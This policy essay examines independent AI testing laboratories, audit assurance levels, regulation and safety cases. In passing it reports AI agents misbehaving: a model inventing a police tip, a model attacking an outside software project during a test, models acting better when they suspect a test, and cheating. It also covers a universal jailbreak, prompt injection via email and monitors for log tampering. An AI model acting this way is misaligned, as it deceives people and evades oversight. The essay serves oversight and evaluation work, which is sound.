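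The federal proposals do combine licences with compulsory assessments. The Great American AI Act would have the federal AI centre license the IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a licensing body should not carry out evaluations, but this centre does, so it could be judging laboratories whose findings contradict its own. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might persuade cautious firms to take on the work, but it would remove one of the few penalties for carelessness.

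The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk products, such as some medical devices and hiring tools, to show that they comply with it. National authorities designate outside bodies to assess conformity, and a maker that needs one can usually choose which. Makers of many high-risk systems, including most hiring tools, may assess themselves. Under Article 84, the Commission designates testing support structures that help public authorities with tests and advice. These resemble a government's own laboratory more than a service for developers.

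For general-purpose models that could pose the gravest risks, the EU relies partly on its Code of Practice. Developers that sign it agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and find no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while experts are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help create more.

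### Evaluation without the power to stop anything

Some campaigners against extinction risk believe that testing laboratories do more harm than good. In their view, a test prevents harm only if someone has to act on a bad result, and hardly anyone has to. Meanwhile, a developer can point to its outside testers as a sign of responsibility. The campaigners also object that testing requires outsiders with a few weeks of access to prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe. They add that people who could be pressing for binding laws spend their careers building tests instead.

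Defenders reply that compulsory testing will be easier to pass into law if competent testers and workable methods already exist. Drug regulation in the United States developed this way, with the regulator gaining stronger powers over several decades, often after a disaster. Even without legal force, tests by government institutes have led developers to fix faults. Laboratories also do not always reassure people. In September the heads of METR and Apollo Research gave senators an alarming account of what AI agents had done.

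The critics are largely right about the American state laws. SB 813 doesn't let California stop a release because an IVO found a danger. In Illinois, a bad audit could help the attorney general sue, but Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest developer the law covers, so a developer might reasonably fear the publicity more than the fine.

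However, the criticism no longer applies to all regulation. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It is unclear how readily the Commission would use that second power against a popular product.

The argument about the burden of proof is the strongest, and better testing alone cannot answer it. Kalkar and colleagues treat an IVO's findings as evidence for regulators, courts and buyers, who decide what to do about them. If no regulator has the power to act, even an excellent report changes little. A law could instead forbid the release of a sufficiently dangerous type of model until an assigned laboratory had enough evidence to support the developer's safety case. A finding of "insufficient evidence" would then delay the release, giving the developer a strong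 reason to open its records.

Such a law would also make the laboratory's mistakes more harmful, because a wrong objection could hold back a useful model for months. Developers would have far more to gain from influencing the laboratory. A government should therefore take the choice of laboratory away from developers before it gives any laboratory's opinion that much weight.

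## What developers and policymakers can conclude from the evidence

How much weight a laboratory's opinion deserves depends partly on what it concludes. Laboratories mostly reach one of four conclusions: the system can do something dangerous, they did not find that it can, the developer's argument holds, or the company's practices match its claims. None of the last three means that the model is safe, though hurried readers tend to interpret them that way.

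### What each conclusion can support

Developers and policymakers can be most confident in concluding that a model can do something, because a single genuine success is enough to show it. In spring 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack, which had 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If testers can rule out cheating, this result shows that the model is capable of a long attack, even if it fails in later tests, though a real company may defend itself better than the simulated one.

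"We did not find that it can" is much weaker. How much weaker depends on elicitation. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that a model without the skill would appear to show it in 1% of tests, for instance by cheating. If the test has a chance d of bringing out a skill that is really there, then:

chance of the skill after a success = d / (d + 0.01)

chance of the skill after no success = (1 − d) / ((1 − d) + 0.99)

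| Chance that the test brings out a real skill | Chance that the model has it, after a success | Chance that the model has it, after no success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 41% |
| 60% | 98% | 29% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% |

When a laboratory finds what it is looking for, the result is convincing even if the test is poor, but a failure to find it is convincing only if the test is excellent, and the laboratory seldom knows whether it is. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed both its measured ability and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. In the 2025 joint exercise, doubling an older model's text allowance hardly helped it, but a limit that was generous then may hide much of what a newer model can do.

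A conclusion that the developer's argument holds can cover disasters that nobody could stage in a test. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports reached conclusions of this kind, but such conclusions are only as reliable as the facts the developer supplied. To conclude that a company's practices match its claims, an auditor needs records and interviews. The auditor might repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model, but this would not show that the procedure is a good one.

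Buyers can easily misread a test of a general model. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* warns that an organisation remains responsible for how its AI service behaves, even if AISI has tested the underlying model. A hospital that reads about GPT-5.5's simulated attack learns something about the criminals it may face, but not whether its own tool for summarising colonoscopy reports gets the number of polyps right.

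### What a useful report includes

"Independent experts tested the hospital agent and found no problems" tells a reader almost nothing. A useful finding might read:

> In 300 trials between 2 and 13 November, version 4.2 of the agent did not switch off the logs. It had permission to edit security settings, and the developer's filters were on. We saw its outputs and written reasoning but not its internal activity. We did not have time to test instructions hidden in emails or several agents working together. This finding expires on 1 March, or earlier if the model, its tools or its permissions change.

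Every detail helps readers notice when the finding does not apply to them. A hospital that uses version 4.3 needs a new test, and so does one that lets the agent read email.

Brundage and colleagues want reports to give the reason for each omission. An omission due to lack of time is a weakness of the test, but a developer's refusal to hand over records may be a warning about the developer. If the refusal has no good justification, they think auditors should draw a negative conclusion about the developer, as financial auditors do in such cases. The report should also record the developer's objections and how the auditors dealt with them. The board would receive the full report, but the public might get only a summary written by the developer, so the auditor should confirm that the summary is fair.

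The same model can be harmless in one job and harmful in another, depending on what it is permitted to do. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, reached a police page about an unsolved killing. It invented a sighting and submitted it through the tip form, but a spam filter stopped the tip. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts or buy things, but did not forbid submitting forms. Testing the model as a writing assistant would not have revealed this risk. Brinsa argues that approval should cover a particular combination of model, permitted actions and controls.

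Findings about a developer's models in general also need an expiry date. Suppose a laboratory finds that the longest tasks a company's best model can complete are a quarter as long as those that would cause concern. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated, the company's next models would close that gap in about seven months, so the finding should expire well before then.

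### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much the auditors took on trust. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to show this. Their cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | What can still escape notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, using its outputs, written reasoning and some documents | Most of the company's statements | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
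| 2, moderate | Months on one or more systems and on the company's practices, with grey-box access and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Problems outside the samples; secret training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
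| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Very little | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policy and its documents. At level 2, auditors can also catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, and they check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Level 3 should expose most concealment, including any undisclosed large training run. Level 4 is meant to work even against someone with ample money who is determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

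They place the best current practice at level 1 because, when they surveyed the field in December 2025, few testers had deep access and each assessment covered a single point in time, usually examining a model and rarely the company that built it. Companies also often updated their systems without giving testers a chance to reassess them.

The paper gives METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report as an example of a level 1 audit. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, but the rating is fair and not especially flattering to METR. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and reran very little, so it probably would not have known if Anthropic had given false answers.

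METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is harder to classify because it approached level 2 in how it studied the organisation but stayed at level 1 or below in how it examined the models. Its length, use of internal data and staff interviews resembled level 2. But a level 2 auditor would examine the key systems directly and repeat a sample of the company's tests, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

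**Why the top two levels are out of reach.** A level 3 auditor has to know about every major training run, including any that the company hides. One way is compute accounting, which means tracking what all the company's chips were doing. Take an invented company with 100,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a year the chips run for 876 million hours. If auditors can account for 97% of that time, the missing 3% is 26 million chip-hours, enough for:

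26.3 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than a third of the 10²⁶ operations that bring a model under the Illinois audit law. If 8% were missing, the company could have trained such a model in secret. Accounting accurate enough to rule this out is technically difficult, and the records would also have to be hard to forge.

Level 3 also requires tools that let auditors examine valuable models without being able to steal them. Anthropic and AISI have tried a secure enclave for this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Level 4 adds logs that reveal tampering, proof that the chips are what they appear to be, and teams of auditors who share no tools or suppliers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 perhaps in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

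### What developers have done with findings

A developer may repair a model after a laboratory finds a flaw, but the laboratory can't always confirm that the repair works. Besides measuring GPT-5.5's hacking skill, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from exploiting it. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's protections for a wide range of requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. OpenAI released the model to the public even though AISI had been unable to run the tests it needed to check the final version itself.

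The repair is evidence that outside testing helps, since a criminal might have found the same weakness. But a model may still be easy to break after its known jailbreaks are blocked. One team needed six hours to find the first jailbreak, and AISI could not say how long the team would need to find another. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe. That is slightly too harsh, because there were other testers, but OpenAI chose them and reported their results.

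Developers have also changed their methods in response to outside criticism. In the gpt-oss experiments that METR reviewed, OpenAI trained copies of the models to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether an attacker could push the models over its threshold for serious biological or cyber risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so the company asked outside reviewers to criticise it instead. OpenAI changed the final training process as a result and explained why it rejected some of the suggestions.

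In a third case, Anthropic revised its first sabotage report after questions from METR. Again, the evidence improved and the conclusion stayed the same. No laboratory's finding stopped a release in any of the three cases. The risks may have been low enough to justify the releases, but these cases can't settle that, partly because the public record is selective. The contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing, which OpenAI said was to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. A developer with that right has little reason to block a report of a fault it fixed, so outsiders are more likely to hear about those faults than about warnings it ignored.

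### What governments have done with findings

Governments have used laboratory findings mainly to anticipate developments in AI, and particular decisions are hard to trace to particular tests. In July 2026 the American government centre, then called CAISI, and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Such a result could inform decisions about export controls or about which models a ministry may use. It could also mislead, because testers who know less about how to get the best performance from a foreign model will make it look further behind than it is. Neither government has to explain publicly what it did with the result.

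These comparisons are more useful when institutes repeat them. AISI found that downloadable models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards on a closed model therefore give defenders less time than they used to. GPT-5.5's results came out around the beginning of May 2026. If the shorter gap held, downloadable models with similar skills would have appeared between about September and December, without safeguards that a developer could enforce. A government that read both findings in May could have used them to set a rough deadline for protecting its hospitals.

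In June, a few weeks after the GPT-5.5 evaluation, the White House issued an executive order on testing advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that it asks developers to give the government up to 30 days for an assessment. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order concerns the models with the strongest cyber abilities. AISI had just measured the same kind of ability, but the timing does not prove that the British results influenced the order. The order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, so officials would have to rely on persuasion if a result were alarming.

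Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the American scheme works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had completed its testing framework in August but had not published it. The following month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The public has to place much the same faith in the government when its test method is secret.

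Britain's AISI lost part of its evidence for political reasons. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. That is a long interruption for a tester who may get only a week or two with a model. Brinsa cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic also launched Mythos 5.1 that month without giving AISI early access, the first time it had excluded the institute from such a release. Anthropic has not explained why.

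In September the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely, and gave AISI a key role. Test results may have a more lasting effect through these standards than through any single release decision, because when testers keep finding the same fault, the standards can require every developer to prevent it.

### Whether a laboratory can certify safety

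The AI Security Institute expressed doubts about certification in October 2024, when it called the science "too nascent". Its aims are still more modest than certification. In October 2026 it said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Demand for certificates has since grown. At a summit in Dublin that same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called recent incidents with AI agents "early warning shots" and proposed a certification process that would adapt as the technology changed. Transformer had argued in the spring that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should decide whether a model like GPT-5.5 is safe to release.

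History gives some support to the case for acting before the science is mature, because a disaster can happen while people wait. Brundage and colleagues note that American drug companies did not need approval to sell a new medicine until after a toxic one killed more than 100 people in 1937. They also blame the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX partly on regulators who let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

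The case against certification now is that experts can disagree about what the same evidence shows. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project during a test. Anthropic replayed the situation and, Brinsa reports, found that Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and newer models between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubted that the newer models were behaving well only because they suspected a test. AISI thought the cause was unclear because the newer models mention being tested far more often.

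If the newer models were as dangerous as Mythos 5, suspicion of being tested would have to prevent 84% of their attacks to lower the rate from 83% to 13%. In the small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, announcing a test cut cheating by 79%. AISI's explanation is therefore possible for a model at the top of Anthropic's range, but much harder to believe for one that never attacked. Certifying a model would require choosing one interpretation, and Brinsa's main worry is who would make that choice.

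People would also tend to trust a certificate too much. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in accounting, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors promise much less. An AI certificate based on a level 1 audit would create a wider gap. The American 30-day window is long enough for a level 1 audit but not for a level 2 audit, which takes months. A government that wanted level 2 assurance before a release would have to let auditors start while the developer was still training the model.

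The two sides are partly arguing about different things. If a law required an audit before release, the laboratory would report which of the developer's claims the evidence supports, and a public authority would decide whether to allow the release. The laboratory would not have to declare the model safe, so this arrangement would not depend on a mature science of certification. Even with a level 1 audit, an authority would have known in the spring that nobody outside OpenAI and the testers it chose had checked GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

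Deciding what risk is acceptable is separate from measuring it. Ziosi and colleagues place that decision at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk, and give the example of a rule that no single failure may cause a death. A laboratory can help find out whether a system meets such a rule, but it has no special authority to choose the rule.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a narrower kind of certificate, for testing firms that work on critical national infrastructure. AISI would help set the requirements, and Britain's accreditation service would certify the firms that meet them. This would give buyers a list of competent testers. The proposal is compatible with the institute's doubts in 2024, because it would certify firms rather than models.

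### How a safety case uses laboratory evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can draw on laboratory findings without treating any one of them as conclusive. The developer writes it by dividing the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyber attacks, and an example of a case that relies on safeguards against misuse. The first kind depends heavily on tests that did not find the ability, so it is only as strong as the testers' attempts to elicit it. As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on the second kind.

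For the hospital agent, the main claim might be that it will very rarely switch off the security logs without anyone noticing. That claim has two parts. The agent seldom switches off the logs, and a monitor catches it when it does. A laboratory can test both. The 300 clean trials already put an upper bound of about 1% on the agent's failure rate. Suppose the laboratory also stages 300 attempts to switch off the logs, and the monitor catches them all. The upper bound on the monitor's miss rate is then about 1% as well:

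0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The hospital should expect at most about one unnoticed failure in 10,000 jobs. If the agent does 20,000 jobs a year, that is at most about two unnoticed failures a year, compared with as many as 200 without a monitor. The bounds on the agent's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both are right.

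The calculation also assumes that the staged attempts resemble the agent's real ones. If the agent's own methods were subtler and the monitor caught only half of them, there could be 100 unnoticed failures a year, even though both tests went perfectly. An auditor should spend more time checking that assumption than running another 300 trials. If the agent also behaves better because it recognises the trials, the first bound is too low, so the safety case needs separate evidence on whether this happens.

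The hospital can see which claims new evidence affects. If a researcher finds that a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent switch off the logs, the 1% bound no longer holds for an agent that reads email, but the result for the monitor may still hold. The hospital could keep using the agent without email access while the laboratory runs new trials. The hospital and its regulator would have to decide whether two unnoticed failures a year would be acceptable.
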